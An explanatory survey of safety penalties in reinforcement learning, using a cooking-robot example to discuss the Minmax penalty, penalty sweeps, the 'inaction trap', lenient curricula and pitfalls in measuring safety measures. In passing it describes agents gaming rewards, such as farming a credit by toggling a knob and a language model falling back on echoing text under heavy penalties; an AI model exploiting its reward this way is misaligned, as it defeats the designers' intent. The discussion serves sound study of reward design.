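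The paper illustrates the Minmax penalty formula with an agent that starts one step from an unsafe state and two steps from its goal, and receives a reward of −1 for every step. If entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the agent goes straight there, because ending the episode sooner gives a higher total reward. The diameter is 2 and controllability is 1, so the formula gives a penalty of −2, and any harsher penalty sends the agent to the goal. Suppose instead that the agent's first move takes it the wrong way a quarter of the time, and that a quarter of its attempts to enter the goal leave it where it was. Controllability drops to 0.5 and the Minmax penalty doubles to −4. If the first move goes wrong half the time, the choice of action no longer affects safety, so no penalty can help.

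According to the theorem, every best policy is safe, whatever the task rewards are, if the reward in unsafe states is below the Minmax penalty, and the best policy is unsafe if that reward is above it. A designer needs the first claim. The second is too strong, even for the small example just described. With the quarter chance of error, any value below about −2.33 already makes heading for the goal the better choice, so −4 is more than enough. The 2024 poster for *ROSARL* redefines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that works and replaces the exact formula with a lower and an upper bound based on diameter and controllability. It also reports that estimating the exact value is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

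For the stove, the formula gives a much larger penalty than necessary. The theory requires a negative reward for waiting, so suppose each step before dinner gives a reward of −0.01. With a perfect knob and a diameter of 12, the Minmax penalty is about −12, but any final reward below 0.98 for dinner with a lit burner would make the careful route better.

With the sticky knob, the formula gives a penalty outside the usable range if declining to cook also counts as a safe way to end the episode. The careful cook ends safely nine times in ten and the robot that declines always does, so controllability is 0.1 and the Minmax penalty is about −121. Cooking stops being worthwhile at a penalty of roughly −9, which corresponds to the ceiling of c = 10, so the robot declines. That is correct by the paper's definition, since not cooking has the lowest chance of leaving a burner on, but the penalty is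 far too large for a user who wants the robot to make dinner.

#### Learning the penalty during training

The practical algorithm doesn't calculate diameter or controllability. Most reinforcement learning programs already keep a value estimate for each state, meaning the return they expect from there. The algorithm records the lowest and highest estimates so far, V_min and V_max, and whenever the agent enters an unsafe state it replaces the reward with

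$$\min\{R_{\min},\; V_{\min} - V_{\max}\}$$

If the cooking robot's estimates ran from 0 to 0.9, dinner with a lit burner would score −0.9 instead of 1. That equals an end-of-episode penalty of 1.9, well within the usable range for the sticky knob. The penalty can grow later, because after the robot serves some dinners with the burner lit, its estimate for the moment before serving falls towards −0.9, which lowers V_min and makes the next penalty larger. The paper relies on this increase to make up for leaving out controllability, since accidents are more common where actions are unreliable.

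However, the penalty never decreases, because the recorded extremes only move outwards. A single value estimate that is far too high early in training therefore makes the penalty larger for the rest of the run.

Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues published the method in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026. Their abstract no longer mentions an exact formula. The penalty is the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates. It works with any standard training algorithm and adds no settings for the designer to tune.

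#### Results against constrained methods

The first test in *ROSARL* is a small grid with lava beside the starting square, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a reward of −0.1 for each step. The learned penalty stayed below 3 and rose with the chance that a random move would replace the agent's own. Failures also rose, which was inevitable with lava next to the start. *ROSARL* also tests fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small ones produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty fell at a reasonable point between the two.

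The main test uses a simulated robot that drives to a series of goals among hazards. The researchers changed the standard task so that touching a hazard ends the episode with a reward of −1. They compared their method with TRPO, an ordinary training algorithm, and with two constrained methods, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which keep a separate safety cost under a limit. They ran each method 10 times.

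The other three methods earned high returns but kept colliding, because they had learned to collect reward quickly by taking short, risky routes. The agent with the Minmax penalty failed far less often and still reached its goals, though its return was lower. Some of that drop comes from the task's progress reward, which the agent gets for moving towards the goal, so detours reduce its return.

All the agents received a reward of −1 for a collision, so TRPO wasn't training on task reward alone. Its results show that a fixed penalty of 1 was too small for this task, and the learned penalty worked better.

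The comparison with constrained methods is less clear, because their performance depends heavily on the cost limit, and neither limit the *ROSARL* researchers tried shows them at their best. The researchers set it to 0, the best value they found. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, ran both constrained methods and a closely related one with the same limit on a different task. The agents failed to improve and still had costs above zero. The *ROSARL* researchers also tried the usual limit of 25, which has no effect because each episode ends at the first collision.

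The stove example is closer to the original version of the driving task, in which touching a hazard doesn't end the episode and the robot can carry on to its goal. The robot received the learned penalty at every step it spent in a hazard. It touched hazards less than robots trained with the other methods, but it struggled to earn reward. The paper attributes this to the task falling outside the conditions of its theory, which sets the penalty for an event that can happen only once per episode. Here the robot could receive the penalty many times, as could a robot that leaves a burner on and still serves dinner.

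### Two older sweeps over penalty size

Two older experiments varied the penalty by hand. Both used agents trained from scratch on one narrow task, so they are not a guide to what current systems can learn, but they show how the trade-off looked in practice.

Zhang and colleagues used a task called Stabilization, in which a cart balances a pole. The agent earns 1 for each step the pole stays up, and a step counts as unsafe if the pole leans or swings too far. The safety penalty takes the simplest possible form,

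$$r' = r - \sigma c$$

where c is now 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, and σ is the size of the penalty. The researchers trained agents with several values of σ and found the trade-off between return and safety cumbersome to manage. Too small a penalty may not produce caution, they argue, and too large a one can leave the agent too timid to explore.

Their other results show that safety and reward barely conflict on this task. Without any penalty, the agent earned 238.5 and was unsafe on 12.9 per cent of steps. A constrained method that adjusts its own penalty during training earned 231.6 and was unsafe on 0.03 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' own method earned 228.2 with no unsafe steps. These two returns are only about 3 or 4 per cent lower than the return without a penalty. If a fixed penalty does badly on this task, the problem is therefore its size or the training.

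Their method contains a fixed penalty too, and its size hardly mattered. It charges the agent only when the predicted future cost of an action exceeds a small allowance:

$$\kappa \cdot \max\{0,\; Q_c - \delta\}$$

Q_c is the predicted cost, δ the allowance and κ the size of the penalty. On a task with a speed limit, the results were almost identical for all sufficiently large values of κ. That fits the stove arithmetic, since an agent within the allowance pays nothing and a larger κ doesn't make the task less worthwhile. (The method also corrects unsafe actions before the robot takes them, so the penalty isn't solely responsible for the low cost.)

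The second sweep comes from Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, which used SafeLife, a grid game where patterns of living cells grow, die or oscillate by fixed rules. An agent has to create patterns, remove them or find an exit, and it pays a penalty, scaled by a coefficient λ, for disturbing other patterns along the way. A separate score rates the result:

$$\text{score} = 75\,(\text{reward}) + 25\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right) - 200\,(\text{side effects})$$

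An agent that does nothing for all 1,000 steps scores 0. A side-effect value of 0.375 cancels a full task reward of 1.

In pattern creation, no value of λ produced a positive score. Agents could earn a fairly high reward or cause few side effects, but not both. All of them scored below an agent that did nothing. Weights & Biases suggests that a safe agent may need to leave this task half finished.

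Pattern removal was easier, and agents generally earned good scores. Small values of λ all produced similar reward and side effects. Above about 0.35, performance fell quickly, and side effects soon dropped to nearly zero because the agents had stopped attempting the task. No intermediate value worked well, because performance fell before safety improved as λ rose, and over part of the range both were worse.

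In the navigation task, the agent could walk through fragile green patterns or through yellow ones that soon recover from any disturbance. Larger values of λ reduced the side effects but left them substantial. Changing the discount factor made little difference. The agent did not reliably learn to take the yellow route under any combination of the two.

These results differ sharply from the stove example, where the careful policy is best over a 450-fold range of penalties. One possible reason is that careful play in SafeLife also disturbs some patterns, so the careful agent is penalized too and the ceiling is low. The stove arithmetic also compares finished policies, whereas a sweep measures the policies that training found. A beginner fumbles the knob far more often than one time in ten, so its ceiling is lower, and an agent can settle into doing nothing while it is still learning, even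 if the penalty would suit a skilled cook. The navigation results don't show which of these explanations applies. There was a route through the robust patterns, but the agents may not have been able to tell the two kinds of pattern apart, in which case changing the size of the penalty would not have helped.

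## What the agent learns before it first succeeds

The best policy under a reward is only useful if training finds it, and training starts from a beginner. The upper limit on the stove penalty c, which was 10 for a skilled robot with the sticky knob, is far lower for a beginner. Cooking has to earn more on average than leaving the stove alone, so the limit is the chance of serving dinner divided by the chance of leaving the burner on:

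| Robot | Serves dinner | Leaves the burner on | Cooking pays if c is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled, with the sticky knob | Every time | 1 time in 10 | 10 |
| Cooks well but forgets the stove | Every time | 9 times in 10 | 1.11 |
| Complete beginner | 1 time in 1,000 | 9 times in 10 | 0.0011 |

A penalty of 5 suits the skilled robot, but the forgetful one would do better not to cook. For the complete beginner, even 0.022, the least that works for the skilled robot, is about 20 times too much. (These figures leave out discounting, which raises the last one if failed attempts run on for many steps.)

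In its first 1,000 attempts, the beginner receives on average one reward of 1 and 900 penalties, and it has a 37 per cent chance of serving no dinner. Until the first dinner, the robot cannot distinguish a task reward with a penalty from a penalty alone, and the best response to a penalty alone is to stay away from the stove. A robot that does so gets 0 in every episode and stops practising with the knob, so it never becomes good enough for cooking to score above 0 on average. Careful cooking is still the best policy, but the robot no longer collects the experience it needs to learn this.

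With only the task reward, the beginner would also get 0 in nearly every episode. But no penalty would discourage it from using the stove, so it would keep making mistakes, including leaving burners on, until it managed to cook a dinner.

An experiment in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) fits this arithmetic. The researchers trained an ordinary reinforcement learning agent in a simulated arena with three apples and a cliff edge. It earned 1 for each apple and lost 1 for falling off. It learned to eat all three apples, but only after more than 900 falls, even in the best case. When the researchers raised the penalty to 5 or 10, training failed to converge. An agent that moved at random ate about one apple per episode and fell in about half of them. Its average return would be about 0.5 with a penalty of 1, −1.5 with a penalty of 5 and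 −4 with a penalty of 10. Standing still earns 0, so under the two larger penalties it beats moving at random. This is a likely explanation for the failures, but it isn't proven, because large penalties can also upset training in other ways.

Agents that start out competent can have the opposite problem. In *TAP* (2026), harm was possible in so few episodes that averaging across episodes nearly erased the safety signal, and the agents became less safe during training.

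### Less feedback about progress

Rahtz and colleagues compared the agent that fell 900 times with their own method, ReQueST. ReQueST learns a simulator from recordings of people exploring the arena, then learns a reward from people's ratings of simulated clips. In the main version, people drew a curve over each clip that rose as the agent approached an apple and went negative near the edge, so the curve combined a progress reward with a safety penalty. In a sparser version, people only labelled moments as "good" (eating an apple), "unsafe" or "neutral".

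The agent ate two apples on average with the curves, but barely one with the labels. Only about 10 of the 500 clips in the first round of rating showed the agent eating an apple, so the learned reward had very few examples of success. Both the curves and the labels marked danger, so the difference probably comes from the feedback about progress.

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) made a similar comparison with agents that play Super Mario Bros. Under the normal reward, an agent earned up to 5 per step for moving right, lost a little for time spent, and lost 25 for dying. Under the sparser reward, it earned 10 for finishing each of five segments of the level, 10 for a power-up, and 1 for defeating an enemy, and still lost 25 for dying. The researchers expected safer play under the sparser reward because the total reward was smaller, which made the same penalty relatively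 larger.

To test this, the researchers used a search program to find a way through the level and record the points where a wrong move could make death unavoidable. They then started the agents at or near these points and counted how often the agents died within 40 steps. They compared three agents with different sets of available moves, each after 20,000 training episodes.

The sparser reward led to less safe behaviour in every comparison except one, which involved the agent with the most available moves on the simplest set of tests. This agent also played safely at one dangerous point where an agent trained with the normal reward did not, even after 80,000 episodes. At most other points, especially early in the level, agents trained with the sparser reward did worse.

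The researchers suggest that the sparser reward may simply have trained the agents less well. When scored with the normal reward, these agents fell far short of a benchmark made from automatically generated runs until very late in the level. This only partly supports the explanation, because agents trained with the normal reward for 20,000 episodes also fell short. Comparisons between agents within each scheme support it better. The safest agent under the sparser reward also earned the most reward, and under the normal reward, deaths and reward had a correlation of −0.7.

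Skill and safety largely go together in Mario, because a dead Mario makes no progress, but a robot can become very good at serving dinner while leaving the stove burner on. The Mario result is also weak evidence about the effect of removing a penalty, because both rewards included one.

### Penalties that trap the agent

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, argue that heavy penalties early in training have a lasting effect because the agent overestimates danger everywhere, explores less, and so never collects the experience that would correct its estimates. They connect this to "primacy bias", a tendency of reinforcement learning agents to overfit to their earliest experience.

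Their demonstration uses Island Navigation, one of the DeepMind gridworlds. The agent earns a reward only at the goal, and entering water brings a penalty and ends the episode. The researchers made four versions of the map and picked one at random for each episode so that the agent could not memorise a route. A standard agent learned low values for almost every square. It avoided the water by moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out, and did not reliably reach the goal.

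A second agent received the same rewards, but its input included the distance from each square to the nearest water. It learned low values beside the water and higher ones further away, explored more of the island and found the best policy. So an agent could learn the task despite the penalty, and the first agent's difficulty was in telling dangerous squares from safe ones.

This is good evidence that the retreat happens, but weaker evidence that the early timing of the penalties causes it, because no agent received the same penalties later in training. The researchers also tried resetting the agent during training, a known remedy for primacy bias. The resets led to many more failures without much improvement, perhaps because each one made the agent inexperienced again.

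#### Estimating the distance to danger

Designers usually cannot supply the true distance to danger, so Mani and colleagues train a second neural network to estimate it. After each episode, the program labels every state s with δ, the number of steps from there to the first unsafe state. If the episode stayed safe, the label is a fixed maximum. The network outputs a probability for each possible number of steps, and training minimises

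$$L = -\log \hat{P}(\delta \mid s)$$

which is small when the network gave the actual number a high probability. The agent then receives these probabilities as part of its input, and its reward stays the same.

Suppose the robot walks away from a lit burner at step 9. The state after step 3 gets the label 6, and the state after step 8 gets the label 1. If the robot switches the burner off on another evening, the same early states get the maximum label. The network would learn that a lit burner under a pan sometimes leads to an unsafe state, and that a lit burner with the robot at the door nearly always does.

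The main tests added this network to four existing constrained methods. In one task, a simulated hand turns a pen without dropping it. In another, a car drives through traffic. Each pair of figures shows the result without the network, then with it:

| Method | Pen: return | Pen: drops during training | Driving: success | Driving: collision cost during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 4,154 → 7,176 | 6,667 → 4,797 | 9% → 47% | 2,715 → 1,997 |
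| TRPO-PID | 4,809 → 5,963 | 6,629 → 5,311 | 8% → 12% | 2,471 → 2,001 |
| Sauté RL | 3,831 → 4,094 | 9,100 → 6,316 | 8% → 15% | 10,170 → 8,682 |
| CRPO | 7,893 → 8,800 | 5,752 → 4,626 | 22% → 53% | 2,966 → 2,889 |

Every pair improved on both task and safety. On a navigation task, CPO's return also rose from 6.25 to 11.63, while its cost fell from 1.61 to 1.49 per 100 steps. These averages come from five runs, and the results varied a lot between runs. For example, CPO's 47 per cent success rate at driving has a standard deviation of 34 percentage points.

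These tasks show that better information about danger helps constrained agents. But they all reward progress, such as turning the pen closer to its target, so only Island Navigation reproduces the beginner's problem of getting penalties and no reward at all.

In the pen task, Mani and colleagues trained CPO with progressively stricter limits on drops, which they treat as equivalent to heavier penalties. As the limits tightened, the hand dropped the pen less often but also turned it less well. At a limit of 0.01 drops per episode, it learned not to move.

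The network also misses some unsafe states. It looks only 40 or 80 steps ahead, so it treats a state as safe when disaster is unavoidable but further away than that.

#### Missing the safe route

A safe route to the goal helps an agent only if the agent finds it. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze with two routes to a goal that gives a reward of 16. The short route has a safety cost of 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present. The long route always has a safety cost of 4. The agent must keep the cost below 5 even in the worst 5 per cent of episodes, so only the long route is acceptable.

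WCSAC, an existing risk-averse method, found the long route in 6 of 10 training runs when the guard appeared in 15 per cent of episodes, and in 3 of 10 when it appeared in 10 per cent. In the other runs, it could get stuck taking neither route, even though the agent loses 1 point for each of the first 32 steps. The researchers think it overestimated the penalty for taking the long route.

Their method, ORAC, keeps several estimates of each action's value and cost. While exploring, it uses optimistic versions of both:

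$$\hat{Q}_R = \mu_R + \beta_R\,\sigma_R \qquad \hat{Q}_C = \mu_C - \beta_C\,\sigma_C$$

Here μ is the average of the estimates, σ is how much they differ, and β sets the amount of optimism. The subscripts R and C stand for reward and cost. Estimates tend to differ most for actions the agent has rarely tried, so those actions look better until the agent tries them more. ORAC found the long route in 10 of 10 runs and 8 of 10 runs.

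Optimism about danger can lead an agent into unsafe states as it explores, and McCarthy and colleagues don't claim that ORAC is safe during training. Li and Kooij (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, add a control on the safety cost of exploring. They report that this kept the safety cost of collecting data under control on speed-limit, navigation and driving tasks.

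### Penalties that help an agent explore

Some penalties instead help the agent learn before it first succeeds. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) used MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In a version with a longer climb on the far side, finding the goal was the main difficulty when the agent was rewarded only for reaching it. Adding a penalty of 1 for every step changed this, because the agent could then learn from every move.

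The car is penalized for time rather than danger, so it loses reward even when it sits still. The actions it has tried soon look bad, and it tries others. A penalty for lit burners, however, makes cooking look worse than standing idle, which still earns 0. Penalizing the robot for idling would remove this penalty-free option, although the agents in the guarded maze were penalized for waiting and some still got stuck.

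Small penalties have also helped language-model agents. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) trained two agents to find objects by visiting places and opening things. The only difference was that one agent received a penalty, aimed at exploration, of one-fortieth of the reward for success. That agent explored more widely, and its success rate rose above the other's after the first 50 training steps.

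*RLNVR* (2025) describes what happened when penalties were too large. The researchers penalised a language model for repetition, empty replies and echoing its prompt, among other things, and together the penalties outweighed the positive rewards. The model fell back on echoing familiar text, even though echoing was penalised. The researchers cut the penalties by 60 to 75 per cent to restore the balance. This evidence comes from debugging one project, not from a controlled experiment.

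#### Learning when every attempt fails

A safety penalty can also give an agent something to learn from before it can do the task. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, study a common way of training language models, in which the model attempts a task several times and learns from how each attempt's reward differs from the average. If every attempt fails, a task-only reward gives them all 0, so the model learns nothing.

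Suppose the robot makes four attempts at dinner and serves none. In two it leaves the burner on, in one it lights the burner and then switches it off, and in one it never lights it. With a penalty of 0.1 for leaving the burner on, the average reward is −0.05. The two attempts that leave it on are 0.05 below average, and the other two are 0.05 above. The robot can now learn about the burner, but it learns to avoid lighting it just as strongly as it learns to switch it off.

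Li and Shi therefore pair each penalty with a small credit for the safe action. With a credit of 0.05 for switching off the burner, an attempt that does so scores 0.0875 above average, compared with 0.0375 for one that never lights it. The credit needs a limit because the robot could otherwise keep earning it by repeatedly turning the knob on and off.

They also tested a penalty with no reward for success. A model writing mathematical proofs lost reward for each step that the proof checker rejected, and its success fell to about zero in all three runs. They call this the "inaction trap" because the easiest way to make no errors is to attempt nothing. Adding a credit for progress prevented this in only one of three runs. Three other reward schemes without penalties kept working in every run. The penalties were for mistakes, not harm, but an agent that has never succeeded at its task, such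 as serving dinner, is in much the same position.

Another of their experiments used a model too weak to fix software bugs. It took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training with a task-only reward, but with penalties and credits this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in the other. Credits for such actions explain part of the increase, but the model also repeated failed commands less often and made fewer untested edits. Its habits improved even though it still fixed essentially no bugs.

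Neither penalties nor credits help if the agent never tries the right action. In a third task, the model had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. It never did so by chance, and every method that relied on reward alone failed completely. After a single demonstration, the model succeeded on every new example.

### Letting the agent learn the task first

Another remedy is to be lenient at first. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a loose limit on the safety cost and tightens it over the first e_max rounds of training. In round e, the limit is

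$$d' = \left(\eta - (\eta - 1)\,\frac{\min(e_{\max},\, e)}{e_{\max}}\right) d$$

where d is the final limit and η says how many times looser the first one is. Suppose the designer will finally accept one lit burner in ten dinners, so d = 0.1, and sets η to 9. The limit starts at 0.9, which even the forgetful cook can meet. It reaches 0.5 halfway through the schedule and 0.1 at the end. The paper gives a second reason for leniency, which is that the agent's early predictions of cost are unreliable and could lead to excessive penalties.

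*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) instead sets the initial limit at the untrained agent's cost and lowers it smoothly. The paper argues that enforcing the final limit at once makes the penalty swing up and down, which causes repeated violations.

*Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) goes further and leaves out the terms for good behaviour until the robot has learned the task. The program records both rewards from the start, so it can reuse early experience once the behaviour terms are added. The method works best when the robot can learn the task but the behaviour terms discourage the exploration it needs, as with the beginner at the stove.

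All three approaches allow more violations early in training. That is fine in a simulator but may not be in a real kitchen, where a shield could instead block the worst mistakes while the robot learns.

The starting point also affects comparisons between methods. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with agents that lose either 1 or 1,000 units of reward for each step outside the safe region. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the researchers started both their own method and the penalised agents from a policy that could already follow the required path. Otherwise, the penalised agents might have done badly only because they never learned to fly the path.

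## How to test whether a safety measure helped

Suppose a designer fits the kitchen with a device that makes the robot switch the burner off before it can serve. The device's effect on the robot's scores depends on the training reward, so the same device can look useless in one experiment and essential in another. Comparing scores with and without the device under both the task-only reward and the penalty, for four conditions in total, is therefore a fuller test than comparing them under one reward.

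Let R be the score in one condition. The measure's gain under each reward is

$$g_{\text{task}} = R_{\text{task, on}} - R_{\text{task, off}} \qquad g_{\text{penalty}} = R_{\text{penalty, on}} - R_{\text{penalty, off}}$$

and the quantity of interest is the difference between the two gains:

$$D = g_{\text{penalty}} - g_{\text{task}}$$

Statisticians call D an interaction. If D is negative, the measure helps less when the agent also has a penalty, perhaps because the penalty already prevents some of the same unsafe behavior. Calculating D requires results from all four conditions.

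### The stove with a forced switch-off

In this example, a penalty of c = 0.5 is subtracted at the end if the burner is still on. The device forces the robot onto the 12-step route. A robot trained with the penalty may still leave the burner on, or it may have learned to switch it off, so the table has a row for each case.

| Training reward | Return without device | Return with device | Gain | Violations without device | Violations with device |
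|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.904 | 0.886 | −0.018 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty, robot still forgets | 0.452 | 0.886 | +0.434 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty, robot has learned | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the robot that still forgets, D is 0.434 + 0.018 = 0.452. This doesn't show that the device works better alongside a penalty, because the robot behaves the same under both rewards, with or without the device. D is the discounted penalty, 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰, so doubling c would double D without changing what happens in the kitchen. If D is calculated from violations instead, it is zero, because the device prevents one violation per dinner under either reward.

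For the trained robot, D calculated from the return is +0.018, which slightly favours using the device with the penalty. But the device prevents one violation per dinner under the task-only reward and none under the penalty, where the robot commits none even without the device. An experimenter who reported only the return would wrongly conclude that the device helps more with the penalty.

Most agents in training fall between the two penalty rows. If the robot forgets at a fraction p of dinners, the device's gain is 0.434p. The gain is 0.347 early in training, when the robot forgets at 80% of dinners, and 0.043 once it forgets at only 10%. The device's apparent value can therefore differ about eightfold depending on when it is tested.

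The device's gain also depends on how blocked attempts are scored. In the table, the robot is penalized only if it leaves the burner on. If it is penalized for trying to walk away, the forgetful robot loses the same amount with or without the device, and the device's gain drops from +0.434 to −0.018.

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published match to the four-way design. A simulated robot crosses a room full of obstacles, with or without a safety filter, and with or without an extra penalty for proposing unsafe moves. Even without the extra penalty, the reward is not task-only, because it includes a progress reward and subtracts 1 for a collision.

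Their results also show that D depends on the scale. The filter raised the success rate by 47.4 percentage points without the extra penalty and by 7.1 with it, but the penalised robot already succeeded 91.9 per cent of the time without the filter, so it had little room to improve. The filter removed about 98 per cent of failures in the first case and 88 per cent in the second, a much smaller difference.

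### What the hazard does to the task

The device lowers the task-only return because a lit burner does not interfere with dinner, though other hazards do interfere with the task. The next table keeps the task-only reward and a robot that always forgets, and changes only the effect of the burner.

| Effect of the unattended burner | Return without device | Return with device | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
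| Ends the episode before dinner | 0 | 0.886 | +0.886 |
| Halves the reward for dinner | 0.452 | 0.886 | +0.434 |
| Leaves the reward untouched | 0.904 | 0.886 | −0.018 |

"AI Safety Gridworlds" (Leike et al.) handles unsafe outcomes in three ways. Entering water breaks the robot and ends the episode, stepping on a certain tile subtracts 30 from the reward, and the final position of a box doesn't affect the reward.

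When a hazard ends the episode, blocking it also helps the agent complete the task. In one grid from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it couldn't crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps. The agent was not learning, so the reward did not affect either result.

A hazard that halves the reward for dinner gives the same returns as the penalty of 0.5. A safety penalty therefore makes a hazard lower the reward when it otherwise would not. But if the burner spoiled less than about 2 per cent of the dinner's value, the device would still lose more reward than it saved.

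When a hazard does not affect the reward, keeping the agent away from it cannot raise the best possible return and will often lower it, though the loss may be small. In a sample episode from *CRAX*, an agent that ignored safety drove through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent went around most of them and reached 31.

Blocking can't raise the best possible return for any of these hazards, since the robot could have chosen the same safe actions itself. The gains in the table come from a robot that has not learned to do so. If fire alarms keep ending its dinners, the robot should learn to switch the burner off, given enough training. The device's gain would then shrink to zero, though it would still have prevented harm while the robot was learning.

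Researchers can also change a hazard's effect when they build the test. *HASARD* (2025), a set of safety tasks based on the game Doom, has an optional version in which any violation has immediate consequences. Balaji and colleagues let users of their household simulator set episodes to end when something is damaged. These settings make a measure that blocks unsafe actions look more helpful to the task than it would be in a kitchen where cooking can continue after the damage.

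### Common measurement faults

#### Comparing returns from different rewards

A penalty changes both the agent's behaviour and the scale of its return. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Rolling Technique on Realistic Human Models using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot that rolls a patient over. The researchers retrained it with each part of the reward removed in turn. Without the penalty on force, it earned a higher raw reward by using far more force.

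Subtracting a safety penalty from the reported reward can reverse the ranking of two agents. In the easiest version of a weapon-collecting task in *HASARD*, an agent that ignored safety earned a reward of 9.68 with a safety cost of 109.30, and an agent with a penalty earned 5.47 with a cost of 3.67. Subtracting one point of reward per unit of cost would change these scores to −99.62 and 1.80. *HASARD* avoids this problem by plotting the reward before any deduction and reporting the cost beside it.

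Rescaling returns to run from 0 to 1 can still give partial credit for inaction in some tasks but not in others. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* rescales returns this way to average them over six tasks. In one task, an unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner and earned −100. The conversion adds 1,000 and divides by 2,000, so hiding scores 0.45. In another task, where the only reward is 10 for arriving, an agent that does not move scores 0.

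#### Testing one untuned penalty

A badly chosen penalty makes any measure compared with it look good. In *CRAX*, an agent trained on reward minus safety cost met the safety limit in 88 per cent of the easiest tasks, 38 per cent of the intermediate ones and 25 per cent of the hardest. In the weapon-collecting task from *HASARD*, the penalised agent's reward fell from 5.47 at the easiest level to 0.04 at the hardest, where it barely attempted the task.

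Testing two penalty sizes is better than testing one, but if they are too far apart, the values that work may all lie between them. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses penalties of 1 and 1,000, which would both fail on a task where only values between 5 and 500 worked.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a rule for choosing the penalty that other experiments could copy. On the training tasks, the researchers discard any penalty that clearly lowers the return compared with no penalty, then pick the one with the lowest violation rate from those left. For the stove with the sticky knob, this would rule out a penalty of 20, which prevents every violation by stopping the robot from cooking.

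The other settings need equal care. In *CRAX*, three methods scored rewards of 25 to 34 on a block-pushing task. Lowering one general training parameter raised their rewards to about 81, which put them ahead of a method that had previously beaten them.

#### Running too few seeds

A seed is the starting number for a training run's random choices, and different seeds can produce very different agents. *CRAX* trained each method with 20 seeds on eight tasks to see how many seeds a reliable score needs. The 95 per cent margin of error was about 90 per cent of the average score with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, and it shrank slowly after that. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower margin than 20 did, because the first few runs happened to have similar scores.

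D needs more runs than a single score because it combines four scores. If four independent scores of similar size each have a margin of 22 per cent, D has a margin of about 44 per cent of a typical score. A loss of 2 per cent, like the one on the stove, would be too small to detect.

Tests on real robots have the same problem with small numbers. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a robot hand picked up a rubber duck and set it upright in 7 of 10 attempts without a safety filter and 3 of 10 with one. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time if the filter made no difference. With the filter, the hand also completed one fewer attempt on each of the other two objects, so the filter seems likely to reduce completion, but the size of the reduction is unclear.

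Discarding the worst runs biases the results. Leike and colleagues dropped the worst quarter of their runs because one algorithm was unstable. In the stove example, dropping the task-only runs with the lowest return would remove those that had learned to switch the burner off, because they score 0.886 instead of 0.904.

#### Mixing violations in training with those afterwards

Suppose the penalised robot forgets to turn off the burner at each of its first 300 dinners and never again. The device would prevent 300 violations during training and none afterwards, so a test of the finished robot would find no benefit. That result would be right if the robot trained in a simulator, but not if it trained in someone's home, where the 300 violations would have put people at risk.

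The number of violations during learning can differ a lot from the number after it. The unshielded agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* averaged 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 after it. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of industrial planning problems, also found that reward and safety differed between training and later evaluation for several methods.

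*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tests its safety measure well. Simulated robots learn to walk while a separate controller takes over whenever they come close to falling. The researchers count falls throughout training and report the final task reward separately, with ten seeds per robot. On a four-legged robot, the method had 21 times fewer training falls than a standard one and at least matched its final reward. The researchers assume that the controller stays on after training, so the final reward reflects the robot and controller together. A designer who planned to remove the controller would also need to test the robot without it.

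#### Leaving out task completion

A low violation count may only mean that the agent can't do much. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twenty robot-control systems in household scenes, some with hazards and some without. Among the systems that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, low rates of harm went along with poor task completion. After extra training on hazard-free demonstrations, these systems completed more safe tasks but also behaved hazardously more often. Researchers can use the scenes without hazards to tell a careful robot from one that fails at everything.

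### Kitchen experiments

No published kitchen or household experiment seems to have tested both a task-only reward and a penalty for unsafe states, each with and without a separate safety measure. The closest is a plate-placing task by Balaji and colleagues, which compared the two rewards without a separate measure. The damage penalty raised safe completion from almost 0 to over 80 per cent. Repeating the task under both rewards with a filter that limits the robot's force could complete the comparison. The filter could raise safe completion by at most nearly 100 percentage points under the task-only reward and less than 20 under the penalty, so the results should also include the share of remaining failures that the filter removes under each reward.

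In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) train robots on navigation and object-handling tasks, including some in simulated homes. Their method estimates whether the robot can still stay safe. Training uses only the task reward where it can, and only the safety estimate where it can't. Averaged over five settings, the method cut the safety cost by 57 per cent compared with one that adjusts a penalty during training. Since the new method replaces the penalty, the comparison doesn't test the two together. The new method also works only during training, so it doesn't block the finished robot's actions.

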